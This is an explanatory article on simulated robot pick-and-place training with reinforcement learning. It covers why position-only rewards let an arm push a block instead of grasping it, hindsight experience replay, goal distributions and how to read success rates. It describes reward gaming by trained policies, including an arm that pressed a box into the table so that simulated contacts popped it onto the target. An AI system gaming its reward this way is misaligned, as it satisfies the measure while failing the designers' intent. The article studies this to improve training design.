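# Pushing and sliding instead of grasping in simulated pick-and-place tasks

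## The task, and why a reward based on object position accepts a push

In a pick-and-place task, a robot arm must grasp an object, lift it and put it at a target position. Researchers often train the arm in a physics simulator first, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out movements, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards movements that bring a higher total reward. Arms trained this way have repeatedly learned to push the object to the target, or hit it so that it slides there, instead of picking it up.

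A block lies on a table, with its target 15 cm away on the same tabletop. A two-finger gripper starts 13.5 cm higher than the block and off to one side. It comes down behind the block and pushes it along the surface to the target without ever closing its fingers. From then on, the arm receives the maximum reward on every step, as it would if it had picked the block up and placed it there.

The distances in this example fit FetchPickAndPlace, a public simulated task built around the Fetch robot, an arm with seven joints and a parallel gripper. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, the documentation for the current version, each attempt, or episode, lasts 50 steps at 25 steps per second, so the arm has two seconds. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next movement, and training adjusts it. The goal is the target position for the block. The simulator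 draws a new goal at the start of each episode, and the rule for drawing it is called the goal distribution. The block counts as having arrived when it is within 5 cm of the goal, a distance called the tolerance.

### What goes into the reward

Two reward formulas recur in these tasks. The sparse reward has only two values:

r = −1 while |object − goal| > tolerance, and r = 0 otherwise.

The dense reward changes gradually with the distance that remains:

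r = −|object − goal|.

Both rewards depend only on the object's current and target positions and have no term for the fingers, contact or force.

The method of transport therefore cannot affect the total. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the block's position after each step, and let g be the goal. Either reward is then a function f(x, g), and the total for an episode (the return) is a weighted sum of f(x₁, g), f(x₂, g), f(x₃, g) and so on. Suppose the block travels along the same path at the same speed in two episodes, but closed fingers push it from behind in one, while in the other the fingers hold it and drag it across the table. The matching terms of the two sums are equal, so the returns are equal for any f and any weights. An algorithm that ranks behaviour by its return ranks the push and the grasp equally.

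A real pick-and-place would lift the block, so the block would follow a different path than in a push. This doesn't affect the sparse reward, which is the same at every point outside the tolerance, so only the time of arrival matters. The dense reward, however, slightly penalizes lifting. A block 15 cm from a target on the table earns −0.15 per step, with distances in metres. Lifting it 10 cm straight up increases the distance to 18 cm and lowers the reward to −0.18.

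In the public Fetch tasks, the reward function takes the achieved position, the desired position and a container for any further information, according to the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*. A designer who wants the reward to depend on the grip can add grip information to that container, but has to do so explicitly. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI report that introduced these environments, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) used the same sparse reward for pushing a box, sliding a puck and pick-and-place. They locked the fingers in the pushing task to prevent grasping. The same formula therefore serves a task in which the arm should grasp and one in which it must not, so the formula alone doesn't show which skill the designers intended.

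One good reason to reward only the object's position is the principle that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved and leave open how. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeat this principle in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to Sutton and Barto's textbook. Extra terms that favour a particular method can steer the robot towards a worse solution. The principle works well when the end position is all that anyone wants. "Pick and place" is an awkward case because "pick" names a method and "place" a result, and a position-only reward covers only the result.

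### Why the quicker method earns more

If a push and a grasp bring the block to the target at the same moment, they earn the same sparse reward. Usually one is faster, and the faster one earns more.

Training normally includes a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more than the one before. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used 0.98 for their Fetch arm. Suppose the block spends n steps outside the tolerance and then stays at the target. The return is

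−(1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98ⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 0.02.

This gives about −9.1 for a push that takes 10 steps, about −16.6 for a grasp that takes 20, and about −31.8 for a 50-step episode in which the block never arrives.

With these illustrative step counts, a push that works in slightly more than two out of three episodes has a higher average return than a grasp that never fails. Finished policies are usually scored by the share of episodes that end with the block at the target, and that score would rank the grasp higher.

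Vasan and colleagues call a closely related design a minimum-time task. Every step earns a reward of −1 and the episode ends on arrival, so maximising the total reward means arriving as soon as possible. They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target. Compared with policies trained with other reward formulas, policies trained with this one reached the target about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. The test had no object to move, so it supports the claim about speed but doesn't show which method an arm would use to move one.

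A weaker sign comes from vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes grew shorter during reinforcement learning and attributes this to more efficient movements. Average length also falls when fewer episodes fail and run to the time limit, so the trend is weak evidence about technique.

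The dense reward also encourages pushing. While the fingers settle around a block that lies 15 cm from its target, each step incurs a penalty of 0.15 and brings the block no closer, whereas a shove starts to reduce the distance at once. Plappert and colleagues noted that it may be better to grasp an object properly before turning it towards the goal, but that a dense reward encourages a strategy that goes for the goal directly.

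Pushing is not always faster. The gripper has to get behind the block to push it the right way, and if the gripper is already above the block with its fingers open, closing them may take less time than going round. The formula gives more reward to whichever method is quicker from a given starting position. The order in which an arm discovers the two methods makes pushing still more likely.

### Why random movement finds pushes first

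An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and training deliberately adds more randomness. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the policy's choice with a random action 20% of the time and added noise to the rest. When the arm moves this randomly, almost any contact moves the block somewhere. Grasping is much harder because the gripper has to open, line up with the block, descend without knocking it away, close, and then lift, in that order. A reward based only on the block's position gives no credit for the steps before the block moves.

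In *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023) measured how often random movements touched an object and how often they grasped it. They simulated a Kuka arm beside a table, with five household objects and two kinds of hand, and ran 400,000 random trajectories for each combination of object and hand. With a two-finger gripper that started far from the object, between 9% and 19% of trajectories touched it. With a four-finger hand that started close, between 31% and 54% did. Grasps were much rarer in both setups. In the best case, a chips can and the four-finger hand, 48% of trajectories touched the object and about 0.062% grasped it, or one grasp for about every 770 touches. In the worst case, a cracker box and the two-finger gripper, about one trajectory in 100,000 produced a grasp.

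Grasps would have been even rarer if the random search had also had to discover closing the hand, which happened automatically at first contact. But the ratio overstates how easily useful pushes turn up, because touching an object is much easier than pushing it to a chosen target. It still shows that, early in training, such an arm touches objects far more often than it grasps them.

Experiments with the Fetch arm support this. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) gave the arm targets in the air and the sparse reward described above. Their baseline without demonstrations never solved the task, which they attributed to the grasp because they considered it extremely unlikely to happen through random actions. With 100 human demonstrations, the arm learned the task. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a harder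 task in which a simulated Fetch robot had to put an object on a shelf. A method that gives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states had found no task reward after a billion frames of training. A rival method, which saves promising states and returns to them before exploring further, learned to place the object in 99% of trials.

The baseline of Nair and colleagues already included hindsight experience replay (HER), a technique meant for sparse rewards. HER takes an episode that missed its goal and replays it as if a position the block did reach had been the goal. If a push moved the block 8 cm to the left, the episode becomes a successful example of moving a block 8 cm to the left. However, HER can only substitute positions the block has reached. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* that an untrained policy rarely grasps the block in the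 Fetch pick-and-place task, so the substituted goals lie mostly on the table. Early in training, the arm therefore gets many examples of pushing and almost none of lifting.

A policy that pushes the block may still learn to grasp it. Nair and colleagues argue that if the arm grasped the block even a small fraction of the time, HER would reinforce that behavior. But when every target lies on the table, a policy that already pushes well has little to gain from grasping.

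### When a push is enough, and what a designer can change

A push can earn full reward only if the target lies on a surface the object can reach by sliding, with no gap or wall in the way, and the reward has no separate term for grasping or height.

The tolerance loosens the first condition slightly. With a tolerance of 5 cm, a target 3 cm above the block's resting height counts as reached when the block sits directly underneath. The two reward formulas differ when the target is well above the table. If a target starts 15 cm to the side of the block and 20 cm above it, the two are 25 cm apart. A push can bring the block directly under the target, but no closer than 20 cm. The sparse reward stays at −1 throughout, while the dense reward improves from −0.25 to −0.20, so the arm still gets a higher reward for a push that cannot complete the task.

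A designer who wants the robot to grasp can change the targets, the reward, or the robot or scene. Andrychowicz and colleagues made all three kinds of change in their 2017 experiments, but only the change to the targets was meant to produce grasping. They put the pick-and-place targets in the air "to force the robot to grasp (and not just push)". In the pushing task, they locked the fingers. They also added a penalty to that task's reward after the arm learned to press the box into the table so that the simulated contact forces popped it out onto the target.

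Raising the targets removes the first condition and keeps the reward simple, since the formula doesn't change. However, the arm must then find a grasp before it can succeed at all, which the baseline of Nair and colleagues failed to do. Changing the reward removes the second condition. The robosuite toolkit, for instance, offers staged rewards with separate terms for reaching, grasping and lifting. These give the arm some guidance before it completes the task, but they commit the designer to a particular method. Changes to the robot or the scene can make a method physically impossible, as locking the fingers does for grasping, or make it easier to find by chance. Roboticists often restrict an arm's range of motion to positions that favour grasping, which *First return, then explore* calls an "imperfect workaround".

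## The 2017 Fetch experiments: targets in the air to force a grasp

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI built a pick-and-place task to test hindsight experience replay (HER). They knew of no standard simulated tasks in which the goal changes from one episode to the next, so they made three with a simulated Fetch arm: pushing a box with locked fingers, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and pick-and-place. In pick-and-place, the fingers could open and close, and the target was in the air.

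The policy received the gripper's position, the relative positions of the box and the target, and the distance between the fingers. It returned four numbers, three for the gripper's next movement and one for the gap between the fingers. The gripper's orientation was fixed, and the reward was sparse.

### Where the targets were

At the start of each episode, the simulator put a 5 cm wide box at a random place in a 30 cm square on the table. It drew the target's horizontal position from the same square and its height uniformly between 10 and 45 cm. The team counted an episode as a success if the box ended up less than 7 cm from the target.

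With these numbers, pushing the box flat along the table doesn't bring it close enough to any target, though it only narrowly misses the lowest ones. If the box is as tall as it is wide, its centre sits 2.5 cm above the table when it lies flat. When the arm pushes it directly below the lowest possible target, which is 10 cm up, the centre is still 7.5 cm from the target, half a centimetre too far. (This assumes heights were measured from the tabletop. If they were measured from the resting height of the box, the gap is 10 cm.) The average target is 27.5 cm up, 25 cm above the centre of a pushed box. A box tipped onto one edge has its centre at about 3.5 cm and could just get close enough to the very lowest targets, but those make up at most one target in 65.

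The rule still doesn't specify how the arm must get the box to the target. A box balanced on top of the gripper would count, as would one the arm had tossed up that happened to be passing the target on the last step. Because the gripper cannot turn, holding the box between the fingers is probably the only dependable way to keep it in the air, so in practice raising the target serves as a requirement to grasp.

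Andrychowicz and colleagues explain in half a sentence of an appendix that they used targets in the air to force a grasp. They report no run in which the gripper could open and close and every target was on the table. So they expected pushing, or perhaps saw it in preliminary work, but they don't estimate how often it would have occurred.

### One episode, replayed

The underlying learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), which trains two neural networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given situation with a given goal. Training corrects the critic using the rewards received and shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. Both networks learn from a replay buffer, a store of up to a million past steps from which the program draws random batches of 128.

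With a sparse reward and an untrained arm, nearly every step in that store carries a reward of −1, so the critic has no basis for distinguishing good actions from bad ones. HER changes what goes into the store. In an illustrative episode of 50 steps, the box starts at the origin, and the target is 10 cm to the right, 5 cm back and 30 cm up. The arm wanders for 20 steps, then knocks the box 12 cm to the right, where it stays. The table uses a tolerance of 7 cm and gives positions in centimetres as (right, back, up).

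| Step | Position of the box | Reward with the real goal (10, 5, 30) | Reward with the replayed goal (12, 0, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | (0, 0, 2.5) | −1 | −1 |
| 21 | (3, 0, 2.5) | −1 | −1 |
| 22 | (6, 0, 2.5) | −1 | 0 |
| 23 | (9, 0, 2.5) | −1 | 0 |
| 24 to 50 | (12, 0, 2.5) | −1 | 0 |

The program first stores all 50 steps with the real goal and a reward of −1 each. It then replaces the goal with the box's final position, recalculates the rewards and stores the 50 steps again. The knock counts as a success in the second copy, so the critic can learn that hitting the box from the left has value when the goal is 12 cm to the right.

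The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the arm chooses but not the physics, so the same movements would have moved the box the same way whatever the target. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. DDPG meets this requirement. Both networks take the goal as an input, so what they learn about one goal can carry over to others nearby.

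An episode in which the arm never touches the box also becomes a success when replayed. The box ends where it began, so the replayed goal is its starting position and all 50 rewards become 0. The arm learns nothing about moving objects from such a copy.

Besides using the box's final position as the replayed goal, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replaying each step with goals picked at random from the positions the box reached later in the same episode. Four or eight of these goals per step worked best over the three tasks. The choice could matter for lifting, because if the arm picks up the box and drops it before the episode ends, the final position is on the table, whereas a random later position may be in mid-air. On pick-and-place, though, both versions reached nearly perfect scores.

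*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same substitution to vision-language-action models. When a model fails at its assigned task, the method relabels the attempt with a task the model did accomplish and trains on the result.

### Before the first lift

HER can substitute only positions that the box has reached, as *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) also points out. Until the first lift, every replayed goal is therefore about 2.5 cm above the tabletop. Every real target is at least 10 cm up, so no replayed goal falls within the tolerance of a real one.

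In the replay buffer, steps with a table goal therefore include both successes and failures, while steps with an air goal all have a reward of −1, whatever the arm did. The networks have to extrapolate from the table-goal steps to predict anything about air goals, but those steps include no examples of the gripper closing around the box and lifting it, which is what an air goal requires.

*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point by comparing the distribution of goals the agent has achieved with the distribution it is meant to achieve. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution covers another. If some desired goals lie where the agent has achieved nothing, the divergence is infinite, and trying to reduce it gives the agent no usable direction. In the pushing task the two distributions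 overlap from the start, so HER with ordinary random exploration is enough.

In the same paper, experiments confirmed that plain HER could not solve a harder version of the Fetch task in which every target was at least 20 cm in the air. But HER had some success when the experimenters reweighted the stored experience so that rarely achieved goals came up more often in training. A policy can occasionally learn to reach targets in the air by extrapolating, or from a lucky lift that is given extra weight in training.

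### A box already in the gripper

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from that state. They explain in a footnote that they could not train any policy for the pick-and-place task without it.

Starting half the episodes with the box between closed fingers helps because any movement of the gripper then carries the box through the air, by up to 5 cm per step in each direction. Even the first episodes therefore yield replayed goals at many heights, and the critic can learn how to bring a held box to a given point. In the other half of the episodes, the box starts on the table and the agent still has to discover how to grasp it. But it no longer has to discover grasping and transport together, because the critic already assigns a high value to the situation once the fingers close on the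 box.

With this start, HER solved pick-and-place almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. DDPG without HER failed even with the grasped start, as did DDPG with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Holding the box is evidently not enough when rewards are this rare. The targets fill a space of 30 by 30 by 35 cm, and a sphere with a radius of 7 cm around a target takes up less than 5% of it, so an arm that moves the box at random will seldom bring it to the right place. In this set-up, HER also needed the grasped start, which brought the box into the air and so gave HER positions there to learn from.

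Nair and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original paper, later observed that starting with the block already grasped makes pick-and-place the easiest of the three tasks. They pointed out that this exploits a special feature of the problem, because an arm that holds the block in one known position can reach any target from there. No single state has that property when there are several objects to move, so an engineer would have to look for a suitable starting point for each new task. *Curriculum Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay for Sequential Object Manipulation Tasks* (2020) calls the 2017 version a "simplified pick-and-place" task for this reason.

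Tomar, Sathuluri and Ravindran (2019), in *MaMiC*, object on principle that the environment should decide where an episode starts, and that a learner that can begin from a solved or half-solved state might not have to learn much. The objection is strongest outside simulation, because somebody would have to place the box in a real arm's gripper before every second episode, whereas a simulator can restore a recorded state instantly.

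The grasped start makes it harder to tell how air targets alone affect a pushing arm. The arm did end up lifting the box, but the designers had changed both the targets and the starting state, and they reported that the air targets produced no working policy without the grasped start.

### Table targets in place of the grasped start

According to the same footnote, the team later found that training also works without the grasped start if the target is sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Plappert and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, repeated this in 2018. They dropped the grasped start and built the mixture of targets into the public environment.

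The arm learned to lift once some targets were back on the table, even though the designers had moved them off it to stop the arm from pushing. Table targets give the arm something it can achieve in its first hours of training. They don't require a grasp, since a push still earns the maximum in those episodes. But an arm that only pushes fails every episode with an air target, which limits its overall score, so pushing alone still can't fully solve the task.

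Even when every real target was in the air, HER already supplied goals on the table by replaying each failed episode as a success at reaching some point there. The link between early success with pushing and later grasping therefore needs more explanation. A likely explanation is that the real targets affect how the arm behaves while it gathers experience, because the policy acts on the goal it receives. If that goal is always in the air, the arm never needs the pushing skill it has learned from replay, and it may rarely go near the box. When some goals are on the table, the arm spends those episodes pushing the box, with its fingers free to move and a good deal of random noise in its movements. Eventually the fingers close on the box and raise it slightly. This gives HER its first goals above the table, and as the arm practises those, it lifts the box higher and the replayed goals rise too.

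This is an interpretation. Neither Andrychowicz and colleagues nor Plappert and colleagues support the remark with an ablation, a comparison that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. The footnote doesn't include the share of targets that lay on the table or how much training speed changed.

Kilinc and Montana (2020) came closest to supplying the missing comparison in *Follow the Object*. They used HER to train one policy on the public pick-and-place task, which puts some targets on the table, and another on a version without table targets, then tested each policy on both versions. The policy trained with table targets succeeded in all test episodes of its own version and in 90% of the other. The policy trained without them failed on both. Each result is a median over five training runs, with 380 test episodes per evaluation.

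To reach 90%, the policy must have been lifting the box, since few targets in the second version can have been near enough to the table for a push to reach. It learned to do this even though pushing had been good enough for part of its training. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the table targets, because Kilinc and Montana also removed the rule that the box and the target must both lie in a small square around the gripper, and wider spacing makes the task harder too. They attribute the failure to the smaller share of easy episodes, an explanation that covers both changes.

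Tomar and colleagues provide evidence that HER's trouble isn't only the difficulty of grasping. They made a version of the pushing task, which requires no grasp, in which the box and the target always started far apart. The HER-trained arm didn't even learn to reach the box. They attribute this to a mismatch between the goals the policy receives and those it learns from in replay, as the account above would predict. For their own pick-and-place task, with every target in the air and no grasped start, they say only that a similar mismatch is "conceivable". Nair and colleagues had blamed the rarity of accidental grasps. The two explanations are compatible, because if only a tiny fraction of contacts ends in a grasp, an arm that seldom touches the box will very rarely grasp it.

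Table targets are also not the only remedy. All three of the following methods learned pick-and-place with targets in the air, without the grasped start and without human demonstrations of the grasp:

- Tomar and colleagues trained a second network to generate practice goals, at first close to positions the box had already reached and then closer and closer to the real targets.
- Kilinc and Montana first let the simulated box move to its target by itself, as if it could fly, and then used points along its path as practice goals of increasing difficulty.
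- *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* has the agent pick, from the positions it has achieved before, one in a region it has rarely visited, return there and explore further. A box that has been off the table once thus becomes a practice goal almost immediately.

In each case the arm gets goals slightly beyond what it can already do. That makes the easy-goal reading of the footnote more plausible, and suggests that the table matters only because an arm can reach targets there by accident.

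A result in the 2017 paper weakly supports the same idea. HER learned faster when the target varied between episodes than when it was fixed, and Andrychowicz and colleagues advised training on many goals even if only one matters. A conference reviewer doubted this because the two sets of scores measured success on different goals, and the single fixed goal might have been a hard one.

### Dense rewards and the untouched box

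A designer who sees an arm struggle with a sparse reward will probably try a dense one next. Andrychowicz and colleagues did so for all three tasks, with rewards of the form

r = λ|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ,

where g is the target, x the position of the object before the action and x′ its position afterwards. They tried λ = 0 and λ = 1, and p = 1 and p = 2. With λ = 0 the reward is minus the remaining distance, or minus its square. With λ = 1 it is the progress made in that step.

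None of these rewards led to success on any of the tasks, with or without HER. The team also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term that rewarded moving the gripper towards the object, but these changes failed too. In some experiments, the agent learned not to touch the box at all.

A short calculation shows how that can come about. Suppose an unskilled arm shoves the box by a displacement d whose direction is random, so that it averages out to zero. For the squared distance,

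average of |g − x − d|² = |g − x|² + average of |d|².

The cross term averages to zero because d is equally likely to point in opposite directions. A random shove therefore increases the expected squared distance by the square of the shove's length, wherever the target is. With λ = 0 and distances in metres, a box 25 cm directly below its target incurs a penalty of 0.0625 per step. A 10 cm shove in a random direction raises the average penalty to 0.0725 for every step the box stays in its new position. The expected plain distance also tends to increase, since a displacement that averages to zero can never reduce it. With λ = 1, ignoring discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an arm that leaves the box alone scores zero and one that shoves it at random scores below zero on average.

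Under the sparse reward, a bad shove doesn't lower the arm's reward unless the box was already at the target, so the arm can keep trying until something works. Andrychowicz and colleagues give essentially this explanation when they say that a dense reward penalizes movements in the wrong direction and so discourages exploration. They add that the dense reward measures distance at every step, while the success criterion is whether the box is within a fixed radius of the target at the end.

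The result is narrower than it may appear, because the team tested replacements for the sparse reward rather than additions to it. Another reviewer of Andrychowicz and colleagues objected that none of the formulas was potential-based shaping, a standard technique that adds the change in some score of the situation to the original reward without changing the best policy. The reviewer wanted to see HER compared with a well-constructed addition to the sparse reward. The team replied by pointing to the experiments it had already done, which the reviewer did not accept as an answer.

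A year later, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG with HER could learn from dense rewards in the public Fetch tasks, though it did better with sparse ones. One reason they suggest is that a sparse return is easier for the critic to learn, because it only has to separate success from failure and needn't model distances. OpenAI released the environments with both kinds of reward and encouraged people to use the sparse one, which it considered more realistic for robotics. In some of Kilinc and Montana's harder tasks, however, HER did better with a distance-based reward than with the sparse one. The 2017 paper documents that four simple reward formulas failed in one set-up, and that avoiding the object was one of the outcomes. It does not support the claim that distance-based rewards cannot train a Fetch arm.

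That outcome also qualifies the expectation that a dense reward will produce pushing. The reward favours pushing over grasping once the arm can steer the box, but until then the arm may score higher by not touching it.

### Ten trials on a physical arm

Finally, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a pick-and-place policy trained in simulation on a real Fetch robot, without further training. A separate neural network estimated the box's position from the robot's head camera. The team had trained this network only on rendered images, varying textures, lighting and other visual features so widely that real photographs fell within the range of its training data.

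The arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The team attributed the failures to small errors in the estimated position of the box, since the policy had been trained only on exact positions. They trained it again with random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, added to its observations. The critic still received exact values because it is used only during training. The new policy succeeded in all 5 trials.

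Ten trials are weak evidence. If the two policies were equally good, their seven successes would still split at least this unevenly one time in six. A policy that works 60% of the time succeeds in five out of five trials about one time in 13. One reviewer of the paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues found the robot result "too quickly discussed" and suggested presenting it more clearly or leaving it out.

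The way the team controlled the arm further limits the test. They estimated the box's position from the camera only once per trial, at the start, and set up a simulation with that position and the robot's current pose. The policy then acted in the simulation, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles step by step. If the real box slipped or turned as the fingers closed, the policy could not correct for it, because the simulation did not include that movement.

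The physical trials showed that the grasp learned in simulation could also work with real fingers, at least when the camera had located the box correctly. The simulated scores could not show this, because contacts in the simulator were soft enough for an arm to exploit, as the team had learned when the pushing policy squeezed the box into the table. A movement that depended on such a flaw would not lift a real box.

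## FetchPickAndPlace: a mixture of table and air targets

In 2018, Plappert and colleagues revised the 2017 task and released it as FetchPickAndPlace, which the Farama Foundation now maintains. According to OpenAI's *ingredients for robotics research*, it was one of eight environments the company had already used to train models for physical robots. The revised task reduces the tolerance from 7 cm to 5 cm, starts every episode with the block on the table, and puts some of the targets on the table too.

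Pushing the box is enough to reach a target on the table, so the success rates are harder to interpret than those from 2017, when the box had to leave the table for an attempt to succeed. How much harder depends on how many targets can be reached by pushing.

### How the simulator draws a target

The Farama Foundation's documentation gives most of the rule for placing the block and the target. The simulator chooses a random point for the block in a 30 cm square on the table, centred below the gripper's starting position, and redraws the point if it is within 10 cm of the centre. It then chooses another random point in the same square for the target, without that restriction. The target's height is the resting height of the block's centre plus a random amount between 0 and 45 cm.

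This account omits a random choice between table and air targets. If every target received a random height, almost none would lie exactly on the table. The missing step is in the code printed in *Training a Fetch Robot. Part 2*, a tutorial for users of the Robot Operating System. The program sets the target to the block's resting height, then, with probability 0.5, raises it by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 45 cm. The robot in the tutorial has no object to move, so this part of the code never runs there, and it is probably left over from OpenAI's original. Tomar and colleagues give the same even split between table and air for what they call the non-uniform version of the task.

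### What an arm can score by pushing alone

A perfect pusher, meaning an arm that can push the block to any point in the square but never lifts it, reaches every table target. When the target is in the air, the best it can do is to leave the block directly underneath. That counts as a success if the target is less than 5 cm above the block's resting height, which is true of one air target in nine. The highest possible success rate is therefore

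1/2 + 1/2 × 5/45 = 5/9, or about 56%.

If a push leaves the block 3 cm from the point directly below the target, the block is within the tolerance only for targets up to 4 cm high, and the maximum success rate falls to 54%. An arm that holds the block tipped on one edge raises its centre by about 1 cm and could reach 57%.

For other goal distributions, let p be the share of table targets, t the tolerance and H the height of the highest air target. If the simulator draws the heights of air targets evenly between 0 and H, the ceiling is

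p + (1 − p) × t/H.

Without the coin toss, p is 0 and the ceiling is 11%. If nine in ten targets were on the table, the ceiling would be 91%, and an arm could get a seemingly excellent score without lifting anything. Adding table targets to make training easier therefore also raises the score an arm can reach without grasping.

An arm that never touches the block also scores above zero, because the simulator draws the block's and the target's positions separately and sometimes puts them close together. Based on the documented ranges, about 7% of table targets and 0.5% of air targets start within 5 cm of the block, or about 4% of all episodes. Tomar and colleagues excluded such starts from their experiments.

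### A learning curve that stalls near one half

A success rate that levels off at about 56% could come from at least two very different policies. One pushes perfectly but never lifts, so it succeeds on 100% of table targets and 11% of air targets. The other grasps the block every time but drops it in four out of nine episodes, wherever the target is, so it succeeds on 56% of both kinds. The first policy lacks experience of lifting, which the designer could provide by starting some episodes with the block already in the gripper. The second needs a firmer grip or finer control.

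Separate success rates for table and air targets would distinguish a policy that grasps from one that only pushes. They are easy to compute because the program sets the height of every target. It would be better to split the targets at 5 cm above the block's resting height, since a push can succeed on air targets lower than that.

The exact height of the plateau is less informative. Plappert and colleagues tested each policy on 190 episodes, ten per processor core. With that many episodes, a perfect pusher would score between 48% and 63% about 95% of the time. With only 15, the range would be roughly 30% to 80%.

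Summaries over several training runs can also hide the difference. Plappert and colleagues trained each configuration five times and plotted the median success rate with the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results. If four runs stalled at 56% and the fifth learned to lift, the median and both ends of that range would be 56%, so the plot would not show the successful run.

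A curve may also level off near one half and then rise again. This would fit the earlier suggestion that table targets help because practice at pushing leads to accidental grasps. Separate curves for table and air targets would test this. If the suggestion is right, success on table targets should rise well before success on high air targets, and training runs that never learn to push should rarely learn to lift.

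### What a push earns under the dense reward

In the earlier example, where the target is 15 cm to the side of the block and 20 cm up, a perfect push achieves a fifth of the possible improvement in the dense reward. This share depends strongly on the target's height, as these figures show for a target 15 cm to the side.

| Height of target above resting block | Distance at the start | Distance after a perfect push | Share of the distance removed |
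|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 15.0 cm | 0 cm | 100% |
| 5 cm | 15.8 cm | 5 cm | 68% |
| 10 cm | 18.0 cm | 10 cm | 45% |
| 20 cm | 25.0 cm | 20 cm | 20% |
| 45 cm | 47.4 cm | 45 cm | 5% |

When the target is high, a reliable grasp still gets a much higher return than a push, but an unreliable one can do worse. For a target 20 cm up, assume as before that a push takes 10 steps and a grasp 20, with the block at rest for the first 10 of those 20. Over a 50-step episode, ignoring discounting, the return is about −10.2 for a push, about −3.8 for a successful grasp, and −12.5 for a failed grasp that leaves the block where it was. Trying to grasp therefore beats pushing, on average, only if more than about 27% of attempts succeed. An arm that has just learned to push and grasps successfully once in twenty attempts gets a lower return if it practises grasping.

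The sparse reward has no such threshold. A push and a failed grasp both score −50 for this target, so even one successful grasp in a hundred episodes raises the average.

The arm could avoid the threshold by pushing the block under the target first and trying to grasp it there. A failed grasp would then not reduce the reward unless the gripper knocked the block away. Perhaps some policies learn in this order, since DDPG with HER did learn from dense rewards in Plappert and colleagues' tests. Without HER, DDPG typically learned more easily from dense rewards than from sparse ones. However, a rising dense return is weak evidence of grasping, because pushing alone raises it.

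The average final distance can serve as a check, like the 56% success rate. A perfect pusher finishes at the target in the table half of the episodes and an average of 22.5 cm below it in the air half, so its overall average distance is about 11 cm. If a training run levels off at that distance, the arm may not be lifting the block at all.

### What trained arms have scored

Plappert and colleagues compared DDPG with and without HER, each with sparse and dense rewards. Each pick-and-place run lasted 95,000 episodes, or 4.75 million steps, which is about 53 hours of simulated time. HER clearly outperformed plain DDPG. They published the success rates as curves, without separating table targets from air targets.

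Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, gives more recent success rates for ten methods in its leaderboard *Robotic Pick and Place on FetchPickAndPlace v1*. The rates range from 3% to 100%. All the entries date from March 2026, so they probably come from a single paper's comparison. The leaderboard doesn't give the number of test episodes or training runs, so it is a rough guide at best.

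Still, these numbers are more informative because pushing can reach at most five-ninths of the targets, and the other four-ninths require a lift. An arm with an overall success rate of s must therefore reach at least (9s − 5)/4 of the targets that require a lift, even if it reaches all the others.

| Method on the leaderboard | Overall success | Lowest possible success on targets that require a lift |
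|---|---|---|
| DDPG with HER | 88% | 73% |
| DDPG with energy-based prioritization | 94% | 86% |
| DDPG with curriculum-guided HER | 97% | 93% |
| DDPG without HER | 7% | 0% |

All three methods that use HER must have learned to lift. They may differ more in lifting than in overall score, where ordinary and curriculum-guided HER are nine points apart. If all the failures were on targets that require a lift, ordinary HER failed on 27% of these targets and curriculum-guided HER on about 7%. Plain DDPG scored 7%, close to the 4% that an arm would score by leaving the block alone.

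Hobbyists can now solve the task completely. In *SAC + HER on FetchPickAndPlace-v4*, posted on a website for sharing trained models, the user hhmm1122 reports a success rate of 100% over at least 30 test episodes after 1.5 million training steps, about a third as many as Plappert and colleagues used. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is a newer algorithm than DDPG that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied during training. An arm that pushed perfectly but never lifted the block would succeed in all 30 episodes only about once in 45 million tries, so this arm certainly lifts the block.

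The average return confirms that the model did more than push. It was about −9.7 per episode, so the block spent an average of just under ten steps outside the tolerance. An arm that only pushes fails in four episodes out of nine and earns −50 in each, so its average couldn't be higher than about −22 even if its successful pushes took no time. We can therefore use the average return to detect such an arm even when nobody has separated the success rates by height.

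Scores from different years may not be strictly comparable. The leaderboard is for version 1 of the environment, whereas hhmm1122 used version 4. In between, version 3 fixed a bug that had kept the environment from resetting its internal state properly, according to the Farama Foundation's version history. In a newer use of the task, a library documented in galilai-group's *gymnasium robotics* includes version 3 for training world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will change.

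### Changing which goals the arm replays

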